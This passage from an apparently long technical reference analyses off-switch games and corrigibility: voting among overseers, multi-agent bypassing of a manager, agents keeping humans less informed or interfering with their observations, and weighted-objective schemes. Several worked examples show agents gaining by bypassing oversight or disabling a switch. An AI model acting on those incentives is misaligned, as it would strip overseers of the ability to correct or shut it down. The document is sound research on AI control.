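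An ordinary off switch allows only two outcomes, so the exception covers it. If a majority vote decides between proceeding and shutting down, Ben can't gain by pressing the switch when he wants the action to proceed. But repeated decisions required a third reply, "wait", so that an overseer could reject one action without ending the run, and the exception doesn't apply when there are three outcomes.

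Suppose three people vote on whether the agent should proceed, wait or shut down. The most popular option wins, and the agent breaks ties at random. One voter values her first, second and third choices at *x*, *y* and *z*, which add up to 1. Of the other two voters, one votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes for her favourite, there is a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets *y*. She therefore votes dishonestly when *y* is above 1/3.

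Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible sets of values give a voter an opportunity of this kind. The share falls to a ninth if voting for an option also gives her that option's payoff directly, with the same weight as the group's result. Voting for her second choice then lowers her direct payoff by *x* − *y*, so she does it only if *y* − 1/3 is larger than *x* − *y*.

An arrangement is called collegial if people get enough of their payoff from their own actions. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M and a person gives the direct result of her action more than M times the weight of the agent's response, honesty is always best. In a single choice, she would lose more than M directly by lying, and she could gain at most M from changing what the agent does. An office assistant that watches people do their own work might learn their real preferences this way. A person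 who lies by pressing a switch usually has no such direct loss.

Payments can instead give people a reason to report their preferences truthfully. Fickinger and colleagues mention the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which a person whose report changes the decision pays for the loss this causes to others. Suppose an action is worth 10 to Ana and would make Ben lose 4. If Ben claims he would lose 11, he stops the action but has to pay 10, so he does better to tell the truth. The agent can then add up the gains and losses correctly, and deferring is worth 10.08 in the example with losses of 4. But money measures preferences poorly when some people are much richer than others, and many assistants have no way to charge their users.

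Even when people choose honestly, their choices can reveal too little about what they value. Suppose Ana values three options at 0.51, 0 and 0.49, while Ben values them at 0, 0.51 and 0.49. Ana always chooses the first and Ben the second, so the agent never sees either of them choose the third, although its total value of 0.98 is almost twice that of either other option. Fickinger and colleagues prove that learning only people's favourites can cause losses that keep growing with time, although learning the favourite is enough when there is only one person, who is perfectly rational.

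In one proposed method, the agent gives one person control at a time and carries out her choice only if she hasn't chosen it before. She then has to reveal her second choice, her third and so on. With M options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times the total that this method achieves.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent with several overseers can also choose which to consult. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies how an agent should choose among human teachers when it knows their error rates. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a penalty for each question and a way to estimate how reliable each teacher is, and uses vaccine testing as a case study.

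In the running example, asking a specialist who errs 5 percent of the time yields 4.5, which is 5.5 minus a deduction of 1 for the consultation. Asking a colleague who errs 20 percent of the time yields 4, with no deduction, so the agent asks the specialist. An agent that shares the overseers' payoff also has no reason to keep asking until someone says yes. It gets 4 if it asks up to three such colleagues and acts on the first approval, but 4.96 if it asks all three and follows the majority.

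When people want different things, an agent that chooses whom to ask can leave someone without a switch. Suppose that Ana gains or loses 10 and Ben gains or loses 4, each with the usual odds. Deferring to Ana is worth 6.48, deferring to Ben is worth 3.60 and acting without asking is worth 2.80, so the agent always asks Ana. She is a perfect overseer for the agent's purposes, because the total payoff always has the same sign as hers, but Ben loses 4 in 24 percent of cases and has no way to object.

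### One overseer and several agents

Agrawal and colleagues study the reverse case, in which one person oversees several agents. Their main model has two agents, which each choose at the same time whether to act, wait for the overseer's decision or shut themselves off. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may have different beliefs about it. The overseer knows the true payoffs and chooses noisily among the options the agents have left open.

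An agent is individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when the other agent is off. The group is corrigible if both agents waiting is an equilibrium and no agent in any equilibrium would strictly prefer another action to waiting. These equilibria are pure, meaning that no agent chooses at random.

In one example, the agents control two advertising campaigns under the same marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total payoff is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's is worth −0.48, both with variance 1. The manager's noise is β = 1, so the Gaussian threshold for deferring is 0.5, and each agent would wait if it were alone. With both agents active, their expected payoffs are as follows, with the first agent's listed first:

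| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Neither agent ever does best by shutting itself off. The first does better by acting whether the second acts or waits, and the second then does better by acting too, so the only pure equilibrium is for both to bypass the manager. By their own estimates, both would do better if both waited. But if one agent waits, the manager might run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

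This can't happen if the payoffs are additive, meaning the two actions together are worth the sum of their separate values. The overseer's chance of allowing one action then doesn't depend on what happens with the other. The second agent's choice adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so the first agent's preference for waiting doesn't change. Agrawal and colleagues prove that with additive payoffs, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is individually corrigible, and the argument extends to any number of agents.

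Without additivity, an agent's decision depends on how much its action adds when the other agent also acts. If the other agent acts, the agent is willing to wait exactly when this marginal contribution meets the single-agent condition. In the advertising example, the first agent's marginal contribution is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The agent believes this contribution has mean 0.384 and variance 0.32. The mean is above the threshold of half the variance, or 0.16, so the agent acts.

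Aumann's theorem casts some doubt on this example, because the agents know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which rational agents with the same starting beliefs could not do. But the failure doesn't depend on disagreement. Suppose both agents believe each action is worth 0.4 on average with variance 1, and doing both adds a bonus of 0.15. Each agent would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below 0.5. But if one agent acts, the other's action adds 0.55, so the other acts too. Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure with many other ways of combining payoffs, and call the additive case "knife-edge".

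A perfect overseer, who always picks the best available option, would remove the problem. If an agent waits, she has every option that she would have had if it had acted or shut itself off, so waiting is never worse for the agent, whatever it believes and whatever the other agent does. As with a single agent, an agent has a reason to bypass her only because she can make mistakes.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had earlier examined two special cases. In the first, two agents share a belief about which of two simple games they are playing, and each can choose between two actions or ask the human. If each agent's best action never depends on what the other does, then at some combinations of the agents' uncertainty and the human's reliability, both ask her. If they might instead be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, an agent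 sometimes asks her more often as she becomes less reliable. In the second case, a defender faces an adversary, and only the defender needs to be corrigible. The paper works out what the defender must believe about the game and the human's rationality for it to ask her.

Shutting down several agents can also be harmful even if it is safe to shut down any one of them. *ARCHES* compares this to a hospital, where any one doctor can safely take a sick day, but not all of them at once. A partial shutdown can be dangerous too, for example if air traffic controllers stopped work while pilots kept taking off. The games of Agrawal and colleagues give a complete shutdown a payoff of zero, so they don't cover an overseer who has to leave a harmful agent running because switching everything off would be worse.

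## What if the human misunderstands the agent?

An overseer who knows exactly what an action is worth can answer the agent without knowing how it decides. If she has only part of the evidence, the right answer may depend on why the agent is asking. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the two players follow plans they could have agreed on beforehand, so she knows what she can infer when the agent asks. Benavoli and colleagues treat every parameter of their model as common knowledge. They find that the human has no incentive to lie to the agent about her preferences, but this result also assumes that she knows how it will respond. The calculations below drop that assumption. They are this reference's own unless a source is named.

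### Ways to be wrong about an agent

The human can be wrong about what the agent knows. In the running example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Suppose her own evidence is wrong 20 percent of the time. When it indicates that the action is bad, the action still has a 27 percent chance of being good, so she should stop it. But suppose she believes that the agent proposes only actions that have passed a test with a 10 percent error rate, when it has run no test. She then puts the chance at 77 percent and lets the action proceed. She therefore approves every action, and deferring to her is worth 2 instead of 4, the same as acting without asking.

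The opposite mistake gives the agent a reason to bypass her. If she doesn't know that the action has passed the test, she stops too many good actions, like the uninformed overseer in the earlier example.

She can also be wrong about whether the agent will obey. Suppose an action has a 30 percent chance of gaining 10 and otherwise loses 10. She can let it begin and order a stop if it goes badly, which limits the loss to 2 if the agent obeys. Starting is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 if the agent obeys, but 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 if it doesn't. If she wrongly trusts it to stop, she will start actions she should have refused, and if she wrongly doubts it, she will give up the 1.6. Carey and Everitt's vigilant human avoids both errors only because they define her as judging by the agent's actual policy.

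The human can also easily misread the agent's silence. In the File Deletion Game, the agent's best plan is to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. If the human takes silence to mean that the agent has done nothing, she has no reason to check whether any code failed.

### A human who reads nothing into the question

Garber and colleagues study a human who ignores the agent's choice when she makes her own. They call her "**A**-unaware", where **A** stands for the assistant. She lets the action proceed if

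E[u_a(S) − u_o(S) | O_H] > 0

and stops it if this quantity is negative. Here u_a and u_o are the payoffs with and without the action, S is the state of the world and O_H is her own observation. A human who understood the agent would also take into account that it had chosen to ask.

Experiments on level-k reasoning give the definition some support. A level-0 player acts at random, and a level-k player picks the best response to an opponent at some lower level. Garber and colleagues compare their human to a level-1 player, which fits because an agent that asked at random would reveal nothing by asking. They cite experiments from 2004 and 2006 in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand tended to reason at level 1 or 2. This makes such a human plausible, but the experiments didn't involve AI agents, and a level-2 player might well read something into a question.

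The human can sometimes ignore the hint in the agent's question without lowering the payoff. In the File Deletion Game, she gives the same answers either way, so the pair still earns 7/4. In the game with two private numbers, she needs the hint, and ignoring it lowers the payoff from 0.75 to 0.5.

The human's answers don't depend on the agent's policy, so the agent can treat her as a fixed part of its environment. Garber and colleagues use this to prove that giving the agent more information never lowers the payoff, though giving the human more information can. In their example, she may see the row of the table below, and the agent sees the column. All six combinations are equally likely, and the entries are the payoffs if the action goes ahead.

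| Row | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the exact row, she lets the action proceed only in row 1, because the action is worth −0.5 on average in row 2. The agent's best response is always to ask, and the payoff is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. If she can see only whether the row is 3, she lets the action proceed in rows 1 and 2, because it is worth +0.25 on average across them. The agent then asks in column A and shuts itself off in column B, and the payoff rises to (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

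With less information she approves row 2, and the agent gives her the chance only when row 2 is good. A human who understood this could see the exact row and still earn 1/2. But the unaware human is also right about the agent when she sees the exact row. It asks every time because she ignores its questions, so a question carries no information, and given that policy she is right to refuse row 2.

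Garber and colleagues point out that an agent that could choose what such a human observes might prefer to keep her less informed. The gain depends on the agent reading its own evidence correctly. If it unknowingly mistakes one column for the other with probability *m*, the payoff with the less informed human is (3 − 5*m*)/6. With the better informed human, the payoff stays at 1/3 because the agent asks in both columns anyway. Keeping her less informed therefore lowers the payoff once *m* exceeds 20 percent.

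### Agents that interfere with what she sees

Emmons and colleagues study this incentive in assistance games where both players see only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if the agent could have given her a more informative signal by taking another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first, without knowing the true state.

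In one of their examples, a human asks her computer to list the available versions of a software package. Some versions won't work with her other software, and only the agent knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The best plan is to remove the incompatible ones, so that she can take the list at face value and whatever she picks will work.

If she doesn't know the agent's policy, she loses information about which versions exist when it shortens the list. But if she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer that the remaining ones are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games an optimal agent must take actions that interfere when viewed one at a time. But there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

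They also prove that a human who knows the agent's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Interference leaves her less certain but doesn't mislead her, so they don't call it deception. If the agent changes its policy between rounds, she only needs to know its first policy and its rule for changing it. Calibrated probabilities over its possible policies are also enough.

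A human who misunderstands the agent has none of these protections, even though the agent still shares her payoff. She might see the shortened list, conclude that a version no longer exists, and plan a later project around that false belief.

Interference can also help the agent learn her preferences. Suppose she always picks whichever option gives her the best immediate result. If she is offered two similar computers, her choice reveals nothing about how she would choose between computers that differ more. The agent can learn this by making one of them look like a different kind of machine and watching what she picks. According to Emmons and colleagues, the agent doesn't need to do this if she can tell it what she prefers.

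The agent may also withhold information because the human makes mistakes. In another example, she must choose between two settings. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary names the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. She errs like the noisy overseer in the original off-switch game, with β = 1. With the summary, she compares 0 with an average of 4 and chooses correctly 98 percent of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9 percent of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73 percent when it is 1, for an expected value of 3.86. The agent therefore does slightly better by showing her the summary.

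Emmons and colleagues prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere if the human plays optimally. The same is true of an agent that can send her unlimited free messages. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time and effort, and people and agents sometimes misunderstand each other. In their simulations, hiding some of the human's options let the agent convey what it knew, but also destroyed information that only she had. The more the agent knew that she didn't, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

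### A mistake that makes itself true

Drawing the wrong inference from a question can be worse than drawing none. Suppose the human in the File Deletion Game believes the agent asks only about legacy code. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, so she says yes on 1.0 and no on 2.0. Both answers are wrong for modern code, which is worth −5 on 1.0 and +5 on 2.0.

If the agent keeps to its best plan, it runs legacy code on both versions and asks about modern code. She approves the code that crashes her computer and refuses the code that would have worked. The expected payoff is

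(3 − 1 − 5 + 0)/4 = −3/4.

An agent that never asked would earn 1/2 by running legacy code and dropping modern code. Asking therefore lowers the payoff here if the agent doesn't know that the human misunderstands it.

If the agent does know, it can adapt. Given her answers, it does best to ask about legacy code. She approves the code where it is worth +3 and stops it where it is worth −1. Running modern code without asking is worth 0 on average, the same as dropping it, so let the agent drop it. The payoff is now 3/4. These are the results for each combination:

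| The agent's plan | She thinks it asks about modern code | She thinks it asks about legacy code |
|---|---|---|
| asks about modern code, runs legacy code | 7/4 | −3/4 |
| asks about legacy code, drops modern code | −1/4 | 3/4 |

Once the agent has adapted, the human's belief about it is true, so an outsider who checked that belief against the agent's behaviour would find no error. The payoff falls from 3/4 to −1/4 if she alone changes her answers, and to −3/4 if the agent alone returns to its best plan. They are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, although both would be better off at 7/4.

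An agent that plans ahead can sometimes escape by accepting losses for a while. Suppose each round brings a new computer and new code. She sees what happens to code she approves, and the first crash convinces her that the agent asks about modern code. The agent goes back to its best plan and waits for a crash, which has a one in four chance of happening in each round. Over N rounds, its expected total minus what it would have earned by staying put is

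N − 10 × (1 − 0.75ᴺ),

which is positive from the tenth round onward. So an agent that shares her payoff may have a reason to ask her a question that it expects her to get wrong, and let her approve code that crashes a computer. Telling her which type of code it has would be far cheaper, provided that she believes and understands the message.

### When experience corrects her

Whether she discovers a mistake depends on which results she sees. Suppose now that her computer stays the same and each round brings new code. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the agent asks only about legacy code and a 10 percent chance that it asks only about modern code. The agent actually follows its best plan and asks about modern code. She sees results only for code she approves, and the agent sees only her answers.

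On version 1.0, she expects approval to be worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2, so she says yes. The computer then crashes. Legacy code could not have caused the crash, so she learns the truth from a single question.

On version 2.0, she expects an approval to be worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, so she says no. No code runs, so she learns nothing and will say no to every later question for the same reason.

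The agent can also draw a false conclusion from her refusals. If it assumes that she understands its plan, it takes a "no" to mean that she has version 1.0. It therefore keeps running legacy code, which fails every time. Both players have wrong explanations that fit everything they see, and they average −0.5 per round when they could average 2.5.

An overseer usually tests her beliefs about an agent only when she lets it act. If she trusts it too much, she will tend to find out when something goes wrong, as long as the damage is visible and she can recover from it. If she trusts it too little, she may never find out, because she doesn't see that the actions she stopped would have turned out well.

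She could find out by approving one request as an experiment. On version 2.0, she would lose 0.4 on average from this. If the agent turned out to be asking about modern code, she would gain 5 from every later request. Before she knows the answer, her expected gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per later request, so even one would outweigh the expected loss. The experiment would be much less attractive if the code she suspected could do lasting damage.

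### Equilibria with false beliefs

The situation on version 2.0 is what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Every player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about the consequences of what they actually do, but can be wrong about what would happen if they did something else. She correctly predicts that a refusal leads to nothing, but she never tests her prediction about an approval.

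In that example she at least considered the truth possible. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea to players whose models leave the truth out. As in Berk's result on misspecified models, which the agent's own errors illustrated earlier, a player settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth. But what she observes now depends on what she does. If she takes action x with probability σ(x), and D_x(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of hypothesis θ from the true results of that action, she ends up believing the hypotheses that minimise

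K(θ) = Σ σ(x) · D_x(θ).

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given such beliefs. An action the human never takes has zero weight, so her experience doesn't limit what she believes about it. If her model includes the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If all the hypotheses that fit what she sees also agree about the actions she doesn't take, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

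An overseer can keep a wrong model of the agent even after seeing many results. Suppose an agent proposes simple actions, which are good 95 percent of the time, and complicated ones, which are good 40 percent of the time but which it wrongly believes are usually good. The overseer assumes the agent has a single success rate. If the two types are equally common and she approves everything, she will come to believe that this rate is 67.5 percent. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, that belief implies she should approve everything. She earns an average of 3.5 per round this way, but would earn 4.5 if she refused the complicated actions. More data of the same kind will only make her more certain of the 67.5 percent rate.

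If the share of complicated actions rises to 90 percent, the average falls to 45.5 percent, and once she has seen enough results she refuses everything, including the simple actions, which are as reliable as before. Because she no longer sees results, she would not notice if the agent later improved or went back to simple proposals.

The human who ignores the agent's choice to ask has a model of this kind, because she assumes that the agent's decisions don't depend on what it knows. Esponda and Pouzo show that their equilibrium then coincides with what economists call fully cursed equilibrium, provided that players see everyone's actions and the true state after each round. Each player learns how often the others take each action and how often each state occurs, but never connects the two. On this account, experience alone would not teach the human what a question means, because in every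 hypothesis she considers, the agent's asking is unrelated to what it knows.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour in a repeated game settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They don't prove that it will settle down, and the players in their proof care only about the current round and believe that their environment is stationary. An overseer would be wrong to believe this if her agent were still learning. She might use its early questions to predict its later ones, even though it has since become confident and stopped asking about the same things.

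Nobody seems to have applied either kind of equilibrium to shutdown. Garber and colleagues leave level-k reasoning and players with different starting beliefs to future work. I think self-confirming equilibrium is more urgent to study, because it requires only an overseer who refuses actions she distrusts and never learns what she missed by refusing them.

### Can the agent allow for her mistake?

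If the agent knows what she believes, it can interpret her answers accordingly. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea for human feedback in general in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. A system that learns from this feedback in the usual way is rewarded for holding its hand in front of the ball, whereas one that knew what the evaluators believed could conclude that they like grasping.

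In the model of Lang and Forré, the true value of what the agent did is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the human likes it. Her feedback is the same sum, but over the features she *believes* were present. If the agent knows her beliefs, it can infer her preferences from her feedback, though some ambiguity can remain. For example, if she always believes that two features occur together, the agent can't tell which of them she likes. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

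Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and suggest using large pretrained models to build a broader model that includes those beliefs. Their proposal is theoretical, and they don't measure what people believe about agents. They cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. These experiments are evidence about how people judge finished work, but not about what people think an agent's question or silence means.

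In the File Deletion Game, an agent that knew about the human's mistake could learn her version from one answer and would then no longer need to ask her, just as when she understood the agent. But if it did ask her about working modern code on version 2.0, she would still say no.

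## Can a guarantee over many steps be designed in?

In the off-switch game, the agent's reason to defer can disappear when it becomes confident, when a shutdown would make it miss later rounds, or when the overseer lacks evidence that the agent has. Several researchers have therefore tried to build deference into the agent's rewards or the rules it learns by. The numerical examples below are this report's own unless a source is named.

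### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, puts a control layer around an already trained agent. The agent proposes an action at every step, and the layer never changes how it does this. A separate policy, which does learn, chooses whether to *play* (carry out the proposal) or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. In the other three cases the proposal goes ahead, even if she oversees while the agent plays. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention because they want to study what would make an agent submit to oversight voluntarily.

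Their first theorem assumes a Markov potential game. In a Markov game, the players' moves at each step affect both their rewards and the situation they face next. A player's value V is the total reward it expects, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The game has a potential if a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player alone changes its policy, its value must change by exactly as much as Φ does. Each value is then Φ plus a term D that the player's own policy can't affect:

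V_agent = Φ + D_agent(human's policy)

V_human = Φ + D_human(agent's policy)

The theorem also needs an "ask-burden" condition, under which D_human doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in some situation. Overman and Bayati describe this as deferring being a burden for the agent, but the formal condition is about the human. Being asked must not benefit the human in any way that Φ leaves out.

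Theorem 1 states that if the agent switches from asking to playing while the human's policy stays fixed, and the switch doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the human's either. With her policy fixed, the agent's gain equals the change in Φ. Her gain is that change plus the change in D_human, and neither change is negative. The result extends to a series of such switches, as long as her policy stays fixed throughout and none of them lowers the agent's value.

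This proof depends almost entirely on the ask-burden condition. The change in D_human is the human's gain minus the agent's gain, so the condition requires every switch from asking to playing to help the human at least as much as it helps the agent. The theorem follows immediately from that assumption, with or without a potential.

The existence of a potential is also a strong assumption. Consider a single round in which asking or overseeing lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount. If the players change their moves one at a time, pass through all four combinations and return to the start, Φ must return to its starting value. The fixed reductions cancel over this cycle, so a potential exists only if a correction changes both players' payoffs by the same amount.

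Suppose carrying on is worth 5 to the agent and −20 to the human, and a correction means shutdown, which is worth 0 to both. A correction then leaves the agent 5 worse off and the human 20 better off, so the game has no potential function. If the human oversees half the time, the agent gains 2.5 by playing instead of asking, and the human loses 10. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of agent, which is the kind people would most want to switch off.

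Overman and Bayati present their conditions as specifications for designers to meet. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward, which makes Theorem 1 trivial. They also describe an arrangement in which oversight always means shutdown and the human values continuing at least as much as the agent does. In a single round, however, this arrangement has a potential function only if the human and the agent value continuing equally. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, a change in behaviour that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40.

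### Safe policies with the least oversight

Overman and Bayati's second theorem uses a shared reward with a large penalty whenever the system carries out an unsafe action, and small oversight penalties whenever the agent asks or the human oversees. The theorem applies when at least one pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action. Among all such pairs, it concerns one with the lowest expected oversight penalty. Neither player can lower that penalty by changing only their own policy, unless the change makes an unsafe action possible. This follows directly from how the pair is chosen, because both players share the penalty.

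An action is "unsafe" here if it is on a list of forbidden actions, which someone has to write for each situation. An action missing from the list carries no penalty, so neither player has a reason to prevent it. The reward also doesn't count task performance. If overseeing the first step would shut the system down, a single early shutdown could score higher than finishing a task that needs three corrections. A third theorem limits the loss in task performance, but only if each correction is nearly as good as what the trained agent would have done. If each correction loses up to ε, the total loss can reach ε/(1 − γ), which is 10 when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

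Theorem 2 compares safe pairs of policies only with each other. Without that restriction, the game always has another equilibrium, in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees. Neither gains by deviating alone, because asking changes nothing if the human always trusts the agent, overseeing changes nothing if the agent always plays, and either action reduces the payoff. This equilibrium exists however large the penalty is. Tong's warehouse robot did not report its damaged shelf for much the same reason.

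Whether the players learn to leave this equilibrium depends on where they start. Suppose the penalty is 50 and asking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, as in Overman and Bayati's first experiment. An agent whose next action is certain to be unsafe gains by asking if the human oversees more than one time in 500. If she oversees less often, the agent learns not to ask.

In that experiment, an agent had learned to cross a 10 × 12 grid along efficient corridors. The researchers then put lava across the corridors in three places. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the route, so she corrected the agent by choosing a safe action at random. Both players intervened about half the time at first and 28.2 percent of the time by the end of training. The rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 training iterations.

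The second experiment used 144 scenarios adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark for language models that use software tools. In one scenario, a user asks for guests to have access to a smart lock without making clear which guests or for how long. Two separately trained versions of a language model with 30.5 billion parameters played the agent and the human. Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The model playing the human learned to oversee in 99.8 percent of risky situations and 2.7 percent of safe ones. If the two players' lapses were independent, about 0.8 percent of risky situations went without oversight.

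These results show that two learners can coordinate on when to use oversight. They are weak evidence about human overseers, because a model played the human and the scenarios guaranteed a safe next step whenever both players chose oversight.

### Deference as a goal in itself

Nayebi drops the idea that deference should follow from wanting to help. The agent plays a version of the partially observable off-switch game with messages, and has five separate objectives:

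1. Defer. It scores +1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off.
2. Keep the switch working. It loses up to 1 for changing the predicted chance that the switch works.
3. Tell the truth. It scores +1 if everything it tells her is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Limit side effects. It loses up to 1 for changing how well the world is expected to serve a range of other goals.
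5. Do the task, for a payoff between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease, with gaps large enough to work like a strict order of priority. The gap that secures deference is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅.

An agent that waits instead of acting gains 2α₁ on the first objective. At worst it loses 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on side effects and 2B·α₅ on the task, and the gap makes the gain larger than these losses combined. With similar gaps between the lower-priority objectives, Nayebi proves that in one round every optimal policy defers, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary side effects. The agent pursues the task only within those limits.

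The proof doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the human. In the running example, where B is 10, the weights 70, 40, 35, 30 and 1 meet all the required gaps if every side effect counts in full. With p = 0.95 and an overseer who errs one time in ten, the original agent bypassed her to gain half a unit. The new agent gets an extra 140 for deferring. It would also defer to someone who decided by tossing a coin, or to the toddler in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' self-driving car example.

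This replaces the off-switch result more than it extends it. The original agent defers because it expects the human to end up better off, whereas Nayebi's agent would defer even if it knew the human was about to make a mistake. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and that the reverse is also possible. If an action is worth −2, not acting is worth −1 and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm. An agent that disables its off switch to do something slightly useful is beneficial but not corrigible.

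To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, a vigilant human and a shutdown that does no harm on average. The rules of Nayebi's game already ensure their third condition, obedience, because an order to shut down always takes effect. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that asks and then ignores the answer.

I think rewarding an agent for deferring is reasonable when nobody trusts its confidence, because the original result is weakest in that case. But the agent then has no reason to stop asking when the loss from a question exceeds its benefit. With a loss of 1 per question, it would still ask about the same action in every one of a thousand rounds, even after the overseer had approved it hundreds of times.

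### Errors and later rounds

Nayebi also allows for objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in its learned reward, and ε_ctrl the reward that it loses through imperfect planning. In one round, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or causes an avoidable side effect is at most

C × (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model),

where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are wider. For the weights above, C is 0.2, so if both errors are 0.1 the chance is at most 10 percent.

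The paper's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, which are averages, but the theorem requires the reward to be nearly right for every possible history. If the agent mistakes acting for waiting in a single rare situation, the error there is 140 and the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent makes no large errors, even in situations its training never covered.

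A guarantee is harder to design over many rounds because correcting a violation now could lower the agent's rewards in every later round. The proof therefore requires the gain now to outweigh the largest possible loss later, which is possible only if later rounds count for very little. According to Nayebi, the discount factor γ must be below one third at best, and designers can otherwise limit the size of the rewards. But raising any one weight also raises the possible loss later. By this reference's calculation, no choice of weights meets all the conditions at once unless γ is below 1/11.

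Errors also accumulate quickly. Over T rounds, the bound multiplies them by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1), which is 421 for three rounds with γ = 0.05. If there are no errors, the chance of a violation stays at zero for any number of rounds.

The limit on γ reflects a real problem, not just a weakness in the proof. Take the weights above with γ = 0.9, and suppose that the agent stops earning rewards for deferring once it shuts down. If it expects an order to shut down, it stands to lose future rewards worth 70 × 0.9/0.1 = 630. By permanently disabling the switch, it would lose at most 230 across all five objectives, so it would disable the switch to keep earning rewards for deferring. Continuation value caused the same problem in the original game, but here it includes the rewards for deference.

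The other parts of the multi-step theorem are weaker still. Nayebi represents gradual loss of control as a number between 0 and 1, and bounds the chance that it rises above a given level. Over ten rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of it rising above 0.9 is at most 96 percent. The guarantee of a net benefit requires the expected task payoff in every round to be at least B, the highest payoff possible, so it applies only to an agent that makes no errors and gets the maximum every time.

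The first of the paper's two impossibility results is that no agent that maximises a single stream of rewards can be corrigible in every environment where it can rewrite its own rewards and some catastrophic states yield high rewards. Nayebi proposes separate objectives as the solution. But a weighted sum of five scores is still a single number, so the result seems to apply to this agent too if it can rewrite its rewards.

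The second result is that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a certain program eventually stops running. A method that could judge every such agent would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. Nayebi then argues that it is feasible to check a limited number of steps by running the agent repeatedly. However, the test in that argument passes any agent whose estimated chance of a violation is below one quarter, so it would usually pass an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten.

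### Accepting updates without giving up the goal

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, modifies almost any kind of goal so that the agent accepts changes to that goal. The agent doesn't need to share the human's payoff or be uncertain about it. In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid heads for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It could take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. The agent has a reason to take the detour if designers forbid it to refuse requests, and it has a reason to trigger requests if they reward it for accepting them.

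Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse any request at no cost. It then predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all requests, and receives that prediction as its reward as soon as it chooses the action. Accepting requests earns a small bonus, δ. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 2, and a request arrives half the time:

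| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| direct route, refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| direct route, accepts requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| detour, refuses requests | 8 | 8 |
| detour, accepts requests | 8 | 8 + δ |

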